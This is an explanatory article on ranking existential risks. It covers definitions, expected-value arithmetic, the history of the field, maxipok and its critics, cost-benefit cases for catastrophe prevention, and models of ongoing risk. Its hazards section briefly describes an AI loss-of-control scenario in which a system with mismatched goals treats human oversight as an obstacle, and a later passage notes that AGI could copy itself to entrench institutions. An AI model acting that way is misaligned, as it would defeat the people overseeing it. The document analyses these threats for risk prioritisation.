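# Ranking existential risks: how to decide which threats to human survival to reduce first

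## What existential risk is and what ranking hazards involves

An existential risk is a chance that humanity will die out, or that some other event will permanently destroy most of its long-term potential. People who study such risks worry mainly about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Governments, foundations and researchers who want to reduce the danger cannot work on everything at once, so they have to decide where to put their next dollar or year of work. The theory of ranking existential risks draws on ethics, economics and risk analysis to study how to make that decision. There is little evidence to go on, because an existential catastrophe has never happened.

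### Extinction, collapse and permanent tyranny

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The paper sorts dangers by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be one person, a local population or everybody. Intensity is how badly the victims fare, and is either endurable (they can recover or cope) or terminal (they can't). Existential risks are both global and terminal. By comparison, a stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global and endurable.

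Extinction risk is narrower than existential risk, since it covers only the chance that all humans die. A global catastrophe is, broadly, any event that seriously damages human well-being on a world scale, though there is no agreed minimum size. The worst global catastrophes would cause extinction and so would also be existential catastrophes, but writers who contrast the two terms use "global catastrophe" for a disaster from which humanity could recover. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza, which killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity, meets the first threshold but not the second. A hazard is a source of existential risk, such as an engineered virus, and the risk is the chance that the hazard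 ends humanity or ruins it permanently.

Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, classifies existential catastrophes by their lasting outcome: a world without people, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form. A laboratory-made virus that spread unnoticed and then killed everyone would cause the first outcome, extinction. The second could follow if a nuclear war or a pandemic killed most people, the survivors lived at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never came back. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives this as a case that is about as bad as extinction. Bostrom suggested that rebuilding might fail, for example because earlier generations had used up the easily mined coal, oil and ores. The third outcome need not involve any fall in population. Greaves's example is a permanent tyranny, in which an oppressive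 regime uses advanced technology to control the whole world for ever and keeps most future people in very poor conditions.

These examples depend heavily on permanence, which is the hardest part to check. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Existential catastrophe* counts a collapse as existential only if it is global and irreversible, so the fall of Rome, which was neither, does not qualify. Greaves points out that someone living shortly after a worldwide takeover could not know whether the regime would last, and so could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had occurred. She explores judging the event instead by how much it worsens humanity's prospects as they stand at the time, whatever happens later.

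She also counts only premature extinction as a possible catastrophe, because humanity will die out some day whatever anybody does, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life. If people's descendants evolved into a different species that lived just as well, she would not consider that a loss in itself. Ord takes a similar view. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, from Convergence Analysis, collects passages in which he explains that his focus on humanity allows for the value of other animals and of successors to *Homo sapiens*.

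*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's standard for existential risk is needlessly high and puts planetary-scale violence in a lesser class. Bostrom did say that an endurable risk may be neither acceptable nor minor, and he called a decade-long Nazi-style empire extremely horrible. But he also described the world wars and the great plagues as mere ripples in the larger picture, which helps explain the objection. His definition sorts disasters by whether humanity can recover, not by how much people suffer in the meantime. A definition can't settle whether recovery should matter that much, because that is a moral question.

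The definition of existential risk affects the ranking. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, so it ranks fairly low on a list of extinction risks. It ranks higher on a list that also includes unrecoverable collapse, and how much higher depends on how strongly one doubts that the survivors would rebuild. Worldwide tyranny appears only on the broader list.

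### Expected value, and two meanings of "one per cent"

Analysts use expected value to compare a small chance of an enormous loss with a near-certainty of a modest one. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. For example, a programme that is certain to save 100 lives has an expected value of 100 lives saved, while one that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving a million lives and otherwise does nothing has an expected value of 1,000.

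Safe programme: 1 × 100 = 100 expected lives  
Long shot: (0.001 × 1,000,000) + (0.999 × 0) = 1,000 expected lives

By this measure the long shot is ten times better, though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Much of the case for working on existential risk relies on comparisons like this, and much of the unease about that work comes from them too.

The probabilities here are degrees of belief based on the evidence available at the time. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk of the day, because people had to act on what they knew. A ranking of hazards likewise depends on current evidence, so new knowledge can change the order even if the hazards themselves don't change.

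A claim to cut a risk "by one per cent" is ambiguous. If a hazard has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction this century, an absolute reduction of one percentage point lowers that chance to 9 per cent, while a relative reduction of one per cent lowers it only to 9.9 per cent. Counting only the eight billion or so people alive now, the absolute reduction would save 80 million lives in expectation and the relative reduction 8 million.

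If a hazard poses a 1-in-1,000 risk, removing one per cent of that risk lowers it by a thousandth of a percentage point, which saves 80,000 lives in expectation. A cut of a whole percentage point is impossible because the total risk is only a tenth of a point. So two programmes that each remove one per cent of the risk from their own hazard can differ a hundredfold in value. An expected-value calculation needs the absolute reduction. To get that from a relative reduction, the analyst has to multiply by the size of the risk, which is usually unknown.

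### The hazards

The AI scenario that leads most directly to extinction is loss of control. Developers build a system that plans better than any human, but its goals turn out not to match theirs, and it treats human oversight as an obstacle. ÓhÉigeartaigh also lists two less direct routes to catastrophe: the use of AI in warfare, and AI that advances other dangerous sciences faster than anyone can understand or govern them.

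An engineered pandemic would start with the accidental or deliberate release of a pathogen that people had made more dangerous than those in nature. Advances in biology lower the cost and skill needed to make one, which could bring it within reach of small groups. Few groups would want such a pathogen, but some have. Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with near-apocalyptic beliefs, tried to weaponise anthrax and carried out nerve-agent attacks.

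Nuclear war threatens humanity as a whole mainly through nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities and oilfields would rise into the upper atmosphere and dim the sun for years, causing harvests to fail. Modelling teams disagree about how severe this would be.

Natural hazards include asteroids and comets, very large volcanic eruptions, and exploding stars that could strip away much of the ozone layer. The leading suspected cause of the dinosaurs' extinction is the impact of an object about 10 kilometres across. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers human extinction from causes unrelated to human activity extremely unlikely. Natural disease only partly fits this category, since human travel and contact spread it, but he knows of no credible account of how it could be the main cause of extinction.

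Climate change doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both think it is very unlikely to cause extinction directly, while Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have left the worst cases dangerously unexplored and that warming could worsen other threats.

### From the atomic bomb to the statement of 2023

The idea of human extinction is fairly recent. According to *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), scientists largely rejected the possibility that any species could die out until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier (1769–1832) showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Writers soon applied the idea to humans. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), everyone but the narrator dies, mostly from plague.

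Scientists began to raise the alarm in large numbers only after the Second World War. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Two years later it introduced the Doomsday Clock, which it sets closer to midnight when it judges that the world is closer to destroying itself. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, with radioactive particles killing most people slowly. The Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists together to reduce the nuclear danger, followed in 1957.

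Those efforts dealt with nuclear weapons. Bostrom's 2002 paper ranked many dangers in one list. Among causes of sudden extinction, he put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (tiny self-replicating machines that could eat up the living world) first, nuclear war second, and the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off third. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, an engineered organism fifth, and asteroids tenth of eleven. Bostrom wisely offered the order only as a basis for discussion. Ord's book appeared eighteen years later. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) lists the dangers he stressed as nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and out-of-control AI, and does not include nanotechnology.

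In between, the field had gained followers and its philosophy had changed. Beard and Torres describe a first wave, Bostrom's, that was transhumanist, meaning it was shaped by the hope that technology will carry people beyond present human limits. A second wave grew after 2009 alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Researchers in a third wave focus more on how global systems fail and have comparatively little interest in ethics.

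Ord's book is part of the longtermist literature, and its estimate of about a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century became the best-known number in the field. He later wrote about existential risk for the United Nations' Human Development Report. On the website of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group that Bostrom directed, he remarked that the UN already worked on individual risks such as nuclear weapons but did less on existential risk as a whole. This makes ranking harder, because an office that handles one hazard has no reason to compare it with others.

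On 30 May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported. The statement calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", but it does not rank the three hazards. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that many other research leaders think extinction from AI is highly unlikely.

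### Which cause, and which hazard

It also leaves open what "priority" means. One question is whether existential risk should come before other causes, such as poverty or present-day disease. Bostrom's rule of thumb "maxipok", to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, is one answer. Another question is which existential hazard should come before the rest. People often confuse these questions, but they should be kept separate because either can be answered without the other. A civil servant with a fixed budget for extreme threats has to choose among hazards however that budget compares with the health ministry's. A philosopher can be sure that survival matters more than anything else without knowing whether viruses or AI threaten it more.

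Which extinction risk to reduce first is a separate question from whether to prioritise extinction risks over other problems. Let V be the value that would be lost if humanity died out. Suppose one programme lowers the chance of extinction from AI by *a*, and another, at the same cost, lowers the chance of extinction from pandemics by *b*. Their expected gains are *a*V and *b*V. Comparing either programme with a malaria programme depends heavily on the size of V, which depends on contested ethics. But V cancels when the two are compared with each other, so their ranking depends only on whether *a* or *b* is larger.

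The cancellation is complete only if both hazards threaten the same loss. Nuclear war could kill billions of people without ending humanity. Somebody who cares mainly about people alive today will count those deaths heavily, and may rank nuclear war above a hazard that is more likely to cause extinction but less likely to do damage short of it. ÓhÉigeartaigh's conclusion is consistent with this view, since he thinks the toll of nuclear war and pandemics strongly justifies prevention even though it is unclear how plausible they are as causes of extinction. AI adds another complication, because how bad a takeover would be depends partly on what took over. Greaves allows that a takeover by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe if the newcomers, or others they created, lived well in large numbers. Moral views therefore still affect the ranking of hazards, though less than they affect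 the choice between causes.

The case for putting existential risk ahead of other causes rests heavily on moral argument about how much future people count. Greaves notes that some theories leave it unclear whether early extinction would be very bad, and that a few writers would welcome it for the sake of other species. Observation will not settle that dispute, but the case also depends on facts, such as how large the total risk is, how long it will last, and how much a given sum would reduce it compared with what the same sum would do in public health. If every hazard turned out to be tiny and expensive to reduce, the moral argument would give little reason to prioritize them.

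Analysts rank hazards using the historical record, models and experiments, expert forecasts, spending figures, and estimates of what particular programmes achieve for their cost. They need spending figures because the largest hazard may not be the best one to spend the next dollar on. That also depends on how much others already spend on it and how much it can be reduced with more effort.

These kinds of evidence cover the hazards unevenly. Astronomers have traced the paths of about 95 per cent of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, so Ord could put the chance of such an impact in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. Nobody can make a comparable count for AI or engineered pathogens. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that some events are too rare to leave much data, that others have no precedent, so researchers must rely on expert judgement, and that combinations of threats are too complex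 for anyone to assign odds with confidence. Ord observed in the passage that Axios printed that people learn mostly through trial and error, and only while they still feel the effects of the last error, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. A ranking therefore has to compare measured frequencies with considered guesses, and AI and engineered pandemics rank near the top because of those guesses.

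## The argument for putting survival first

The case for putting survival ahead of other causes usually starts from a thought experiment in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. Parfit believed that the difference between the 99 per cent war and extinction was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thought most people would disagree, since the 99 per cent war accounts for nearly all the deaths. But the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the whole of that possible history lasted a day, everything so far would fit into less than a second, and the death of the last one per cent would prevent all the rest.

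Parfit pointed out that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would regret all the happiness that extinction would prevent. People who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, and care more about science, art and progress towards a just world, would agree because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries.

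Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99 per cent war recover. If they had only a one in three chance of rebuilding civilisation, that war would already destroy two-thirds of the expected future. The difference between peace and the 99 per cent war would then be greater than the difference between that war and extinction, which is the answer Parfit thought most people would give. If the future matters far more than the present, his ordering holds only when the chance of recovery is above one half, and his claim that the second difference is "very much greater" requires a chance well above that.

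Parfit guessed right about public opinion. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports a survey of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents wanted humanity to prevent extinction, but they did not generally think it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction that allowed recovery. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* (Shulman and Thornley) reports that the share who did think so rose from 23 to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences. Many respondents had apparently not thought about the future before being prompted. The share reached 77 per cent when the researchers asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today, but this figure is weaker evidence for Parfit's view because it depends on that assumption.

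### How many people could live

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom tried to estimate the value of the future that humanity could lose. He assumed that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person exists yet.

His most cautious estimate leaves out space travel. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years, that is 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. If people settle the accessible universe, he puts the total at 10³⁴ years of human life or more. If most future minds run on computers, the total rises to at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

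He then multiplied these totals by very small changes in risk. A millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, so removing that much risk from a future of 10¹⁶ lives saves 100 million lives in expectation. His best-known calculation uses the largest total, 10⁵². He gave that figure only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and considered a cut in risk of "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point".

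Expected future lives: 10⁵² × 0.01 = 10⁵⁰  
Cut in risk: 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰  
Expected gain: 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom's published figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. He wrote that the cut is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰ lives. That would be correct for a future of 10⁴² lives, but he states 10⁵².

The error doesn't weaken Bostrom's conclusion, because the correct figure supports it even more strongly. But if the answer can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without changing anyone's decision, the calculation isn't a very precise measure. The result is so large almost entirely because of the assumed size of the future population. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive now, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 80 lives, compared with 100 million on Bostrom's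 most cautious estimate of the number of future people.

Bostrom concluded from these sums that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk might be worth more than saving a billion lives directly. He added that if somebody saved a billion lives, the side effects on existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. Anyone who accepts this has to judge a vaccination campaign or a new school mainly by its effect on humanity's chances of survival.

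The multiplication works only if humanity goes on to enjoy the long future after escaping today's danger, which is doubtful if comparable dangers keep arriving. It also bases decisions on tiny probabilities of vast gains, and many people object to that whatever they think about future generations.

### Maxipok and the shape of the future

This conclusion led Bostrom to propose maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He meant it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and accepted that there are other moral ends. He thought a rule would help because altruism is scarce and people waste much of it on projects that achieve little.

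Bostrom also distinguished maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can remove existential risk completely, so extinction is the worst case of every action. Someone following maximin would therefore plan for imminent extinction and, as he put it, start partying.

Maxipok treats every future without an existential catastrophe as equally OK. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that this is a mistake even for people who care above all about the long-term future, because some of those futures could be much better than others, and people alive now may be able to influence which one comes about.

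They divide the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Write x for the action and b for a baseline in which the money or time goes to waste, and count a future after catastrophe as worth nothing. The gain from the action is then:

Overall impact = [P(x) − P(b)] × K(b) + P(x) × [K(x) − K(b)]

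The part before the plus sign is the existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The part after it is the trajectory impact, which comes from making the surviving future better or worse. Someone who follows maxipok considers only the existential impact.

Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups can make bioweapons capable of killing everyone. Governments could form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent worse at all later times. If the future without a world government is worth 1 whenever humanity survives, the figures are:

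Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01  
Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05  
Overall impact: −0.04

A follower of maxipok would vote for the world government, even though it would lower the expected value of the future. On these figures, the government would be worth having only if it reduced the risk by more than five percentage points.

MacAskill and Assadi chose the figures to illustrate the point, and the result depends heavily on the damage being permanent. If there is only a one in ten chance that the authoritarian controls last, and they otherwise fade after a few generations with little effect on the long run, the expected trajectory loss falls from 0.05 to 0.005. That is less than the benefit of 0.01, so the world government would be better on balance. The break-even chance of permanence is one in five.

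So it matters a great deal whether anything short of catastrophe can have permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi think it can. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could copy itself exactly, keep backups and check that its goals had not drifted. Groups that settle other star systems might also be able to hold them for ever, since attacking across such distances could be much harder than defending. MacAskill and Assadi think values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to die out. It is hard to see what present evidence could confirm this, since the institutions in question do not exist yet.

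A sceptic might reply that only extinction makes a lasting difference. That view would support replacing maxipok with a narrower rule, to maximise the chance that a civilisation descended from humanity survives. The ranking of hazards would then change. An engineered virus that killed everybody would still count, but an AI takeover would not, even if it killed every human, because the AI systems would carry on a civilisation that humans had started. MacAskill and Assadi observe that followers of the narrower rule would have no reason to work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, known as AI alignment, which Ord ranked highest.

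### Three defences of the two-cluster view

Maxipok would still work well if possible futures fell into two clusters, one nearly worthless and the other nearly as good as possible, and nobody could bring about a future outside them. MacAskill and Assadi call this view Dichotomy. If it were true, choosing among the good futures would hardly matter. Bostrom said that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously.

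One defence of putting survival first draws on Bostrom's suggestion that many civilisations that start out good enough would approach the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who ruled the world might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid learning it to keep his present desires.

A more economic version of the defence is that selfish wants have limits. A person with vast wealth would soon have enough houses and holidays and would spend nearly all the rest on moral aims, even if those aims had been weak at first. But some selfish wants, such as wanting to collect as much as possible, have no limit. People who do spend on moral aims may also have the wrong ones. For example, they could fill the galaxy with temples to a favourite god.

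Another defence is that there is a limit to how good the future can be. Most of us would not trade a future in which a hundred billion happy, free people live in peace, on a restored Earth or beyond it, for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. This suggests that such a future is close to the best possible. If the limit is that low, nearly every future in which humanity survives might come close to it, and survival would be almost the only thing that mattered.

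The ceiling must be low enough for most futures to reach, though, and high enough that the present world is not already near it, since otherwise survival would add little value. A further problem is that badness apparently has no corresponding floor, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures would then differ enormously in how bad they are, and making one less bad could be very valuable. With about 10²² star systems within reach, even a minute chance of one filled with suffering could outweigh everything below the ceiling, in which case human survival would have negative expected value. Parfit had already rejected a ceiling on the value of numbers because it came without a limit on the disvalue of suffering.

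The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is so much better than the others that they barely count. If some ideal kind of experience produces a thousand times more value per unit of energy than ordinary happiness, a future that doesn't aim for it is worth almost nothing by comparison. The evidence is thin. In support, more than half of respondents in one survey rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their next most intense. Against it, perceptions of light, sound and weight grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does too. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided on whether the best uses are that much better.

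They don't think the answer would save the two-cluster view, because different groups may divide the future's resources. If one group pursues the ideal good and controls 30 per cent of the resources, the future achieves about 30 per cent of its potential. That could rise to 31 per cent if people today gave the group slightly more influence. Uncertainty also weakens the view. Someone who gives some weight to two clusters and some to a smooth spread of futures should expect a mixture, which has plenty of probability in the middle.

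MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge a gap in this last step. If the stakes are far higher in the two-cluster case, that case could dominate the calculation even when it is unlikely. They answer that anyone who reasons this way must also give weight to ever more extreme theories with higher stakes, until the expected value is no longer finite. This reply is fair, but it also applies to Bostrom's sum, which likewise depends on a small credence in an enormous future.

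MacAskill and Assadi still regard reducing existential risk as important. They would widen the goal to include any event where today's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, such as the assignment of legal rights to digital minds or the division of resources in space. They show that following maxipok strictly can lead to mistakes. But deciding how much money to move from pandemic defence to space law also requires knowing how much each can achieve, and nobody knows that for space law.

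### What critics of total utilitarianism can accept

Bostrom's calculations rely on total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Creating a new happy person therefore adds value, just as making an existing person happier does. Parfit showed that, on this view, however many people have excellent lives, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He looked for a theory that avoided it without creating equally bad problems, and admitted that he had not found one.

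Many critics also deny that anybody loses out when a possible person is never born. They can accept that a war or pandemic that kills eight billion people would be horrific, and that preventing it deserves a lot of money. But they reject multiplying a reduction in risk by 10¹⁶ or 10⁵² future lives, and so they reject the claim that the tiniest cut in existential risk outweighs any ordinary good.

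Some reasons to care about humanity's future don't depend on adding up lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw that future as a vast shared project, including the search for knowledge and for a more just society, to which people owe some loyalty. Bostrom also suggests a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us. Either view gives people good reason to fear extinction, but neither provides a number to multiply by a risk reduction of a billionth of a percentage point. Bostrom concedes that the priority of reducing existential risk may vary substantially between moral theories.

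Another disagreement is about the quality of future lives. According to Shulman and Thornley, some longtermists put preventing future suffering ahead of making it more likely that future generations exist. These longtermists would want to know what sort of future a programme makes more likely before calling its success a gain.

### A case that needs only the present generation

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They use the cost-benefit test that American agencies apply to road safety or pollution rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, whether or not humanity recovers. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together, these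 give a risk of about 17 per cent over the century, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then propose a package of measures for the United States. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that would search waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, support for nuclear treaties, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

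| Step in the calculation | Figure |
|---|---|
| Fall in risk over the decade | 0.1 percentage points |
| Share of the world's people killed in a catastrophe | at least 5/9 |
| US population | 330 million |
| American lives saved in expectation | about 181,500 |
| Value placed on each life | $7 million |
| Benefit if it came at once | $1.27 trillion |
| Benefit after discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years | $646 billion |
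| Cost | $400 billion |

About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today. That benefit alone is worth about $517 billion, so the package's benefits exceed its cost even without counting future generations. The calculation uses the lowest value per life in the Department of Transportation's range, $7 million, and the highest discount rate in the official guidance, 7 per cent. Shulman and Thornley consider a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk more realistic, which raises the benefits to more than five times the cost. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

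The weakest input is the estimate of the package's effect. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to picture a huge set of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand, which is a cut in risk of at least 0.1 percentage points. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement, and they present it as one. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 percentage points, so it would fail the test if its true effect were half what they claim.

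The argument for reducing pandemic risk is stronger because it relies on observed events and needs no forecast of an unprecedented disaster. Estimates put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the annual chance is roughly 1 per cent, and the measures would need to cut it by a fifth. They would cost less than $32 billion a year.

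Of the roughly $320 billion in spending that Shulman and Thornley list, about $300 billion is for pandemics, with up to $10 billion each for AI and nuclear war. The package could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI and nuclear measures achieved nothing, so the test doesn't establish which hazard should come first.

The argument also does not establish that survival should come before every other cause. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least five million lives worldwide in expectation, at about $80,000 each. That is far less than the $7 million American agencies will pay to save a life. But if only present people count, a donor who could save lives abroad for less than $80,000 each would do more good that way.

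Shulman and Thornley see this modesty as an advantage, because they think the longtermist argument justifies too much. A government that took Bostrom's calculations literally would have reason to cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sustaining underground colonies. Voters would reject this, so the policy would not last in a democracy.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 63 per cent of one American sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. Another sample ranked it sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and thought it would have to be 30 per cent to deserve top priority. A short course in expected-value reasoning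 did not change people's priorities.

Shulman and Thornley expect a cost-benefit policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, because the best measures are cheap and later ones add less. They suppose a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, which makes the total risk 1 per cent. A measure that halves either chance removes half a percentage point if it comes first, but only a quarter of a point if the other chance has already been halved. They don't measure how steeply returns fall in practice, so "almost as much" is a guess. Refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild, are an exception, since they would do little for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only up to the amount citizens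 are willing to pay. At $5 per American per year, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

The two policies also rank nuclear war differently. Ord estimates the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1 per cent. With the same budget, a longtermist government would therefore probably move some money from preventing nuclear war to reducing the risks from AI and pandemics. It might limit that shift, because a nuclear war that humanity survived could leave people less able to withstand the next threat.

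## How much a lower risk today is worth if danger continues

Bostrom's calculations assume that people who survive this century's dangers will also survive the later ones. Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski built a simple model that includes the later dangers, and David Thorstad has used it to argue that reducing existential risk is worth far less than Bostrom thought. Thorstad set out the argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and revised it in *High risk, low reward*. He grants his opponents both expected value and total utilitarianism, and disputes only their arithmetic and facts.

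### If the danger never ends

Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, through this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then:

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and 999 if it is 0.1 per cent.

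Now suppose that a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. People who survive it can expect a future worth v/r, counting the century they have just come through. So the programme gains:

fr × v/r = fv

The starting level of risk cancels out, so halving it from 20 to 10 per cent is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving it from 2 to 1 per cent. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only v, the value of one century of human life. Riley Harris explains why in a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper. If the risk is high, humanity's future is probably short, so there is less to save, while halving a low risk removes very little of it in absolute terms.

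A high estimate of the risk therefore doesn't by itself make reducing it astronomically valuable. If reductions are measured in percentage points, they are worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point gains 0.5v when the risk is 2 per cent a century, but only 0.05v when it is 20 per cent.

These gains are still large by ordinary standards. Ten billion people living through a century make 10¹² years of life, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth would save 10¹¹ years. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) uses about $100 per year of life as a benchmark for the best global health programmes. At that price, the cut would be worth spending up to $10 trillion on. But under this model, it no longer follows that even the tiniest cut in risk beats everything else.

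Thorstad tested whether several changes to the model would restore the claim. Later centuries might be better than this one because more people would be living better lives. If a century's value grows in proportion to how many centuries away it is, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times v, a one-tenth cut gains 0.5v at 20 per cent risk. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut gains 4.5v, and if it grows with the cube, 60.5v. With squared growth and a risk of only 0.2 per cent, the gain is almost 50,000v, because humanity would probably survive into the valuable later centuries.

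Lasting protection helps less than one might expect. An institution that removed all risk for three centuries would gain 3v. A programme that permanently cut the risk per century by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, would gain only five-ninths of v, because the remaining risk would probably still end humanity soon.

### If the danger passes

Few people who worry about this century expect 20 per cent a century to go on for ever. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation which invents dangerous technology enters a "time of perils", and either destroys itself or learns what limits to set and comes through safely. In Thorstad's version, the risk is r for N centuries, counting this one, and then drops permanently to a much lower level, s. A programme that cuts this century's risk by f gains:

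Gain = fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign is the value gained during the perils, which is never more than fv. The part after it is the value gained by reaching safety, which can be larger. To see by how much, suppose the risk is 20 per cent now and 0.01 per cent after the perils, the perils last for five centuries, and we cut this century's risk by one-tenth.

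Added chance of surviving this century: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02  
Chance of surviving the next four: 0.8⁴ = 0.41  
Value of the safe future: v × 0.9999/0.0001 = 9,999v  
Gain from reaching it: 0.02 × 0.41 × 9,999v = 82v

The same programme gains only 0.1v if the danger never ends. Its value falls quickly if the perils last longer or the later risk is higher:

| Length of the perils | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
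|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

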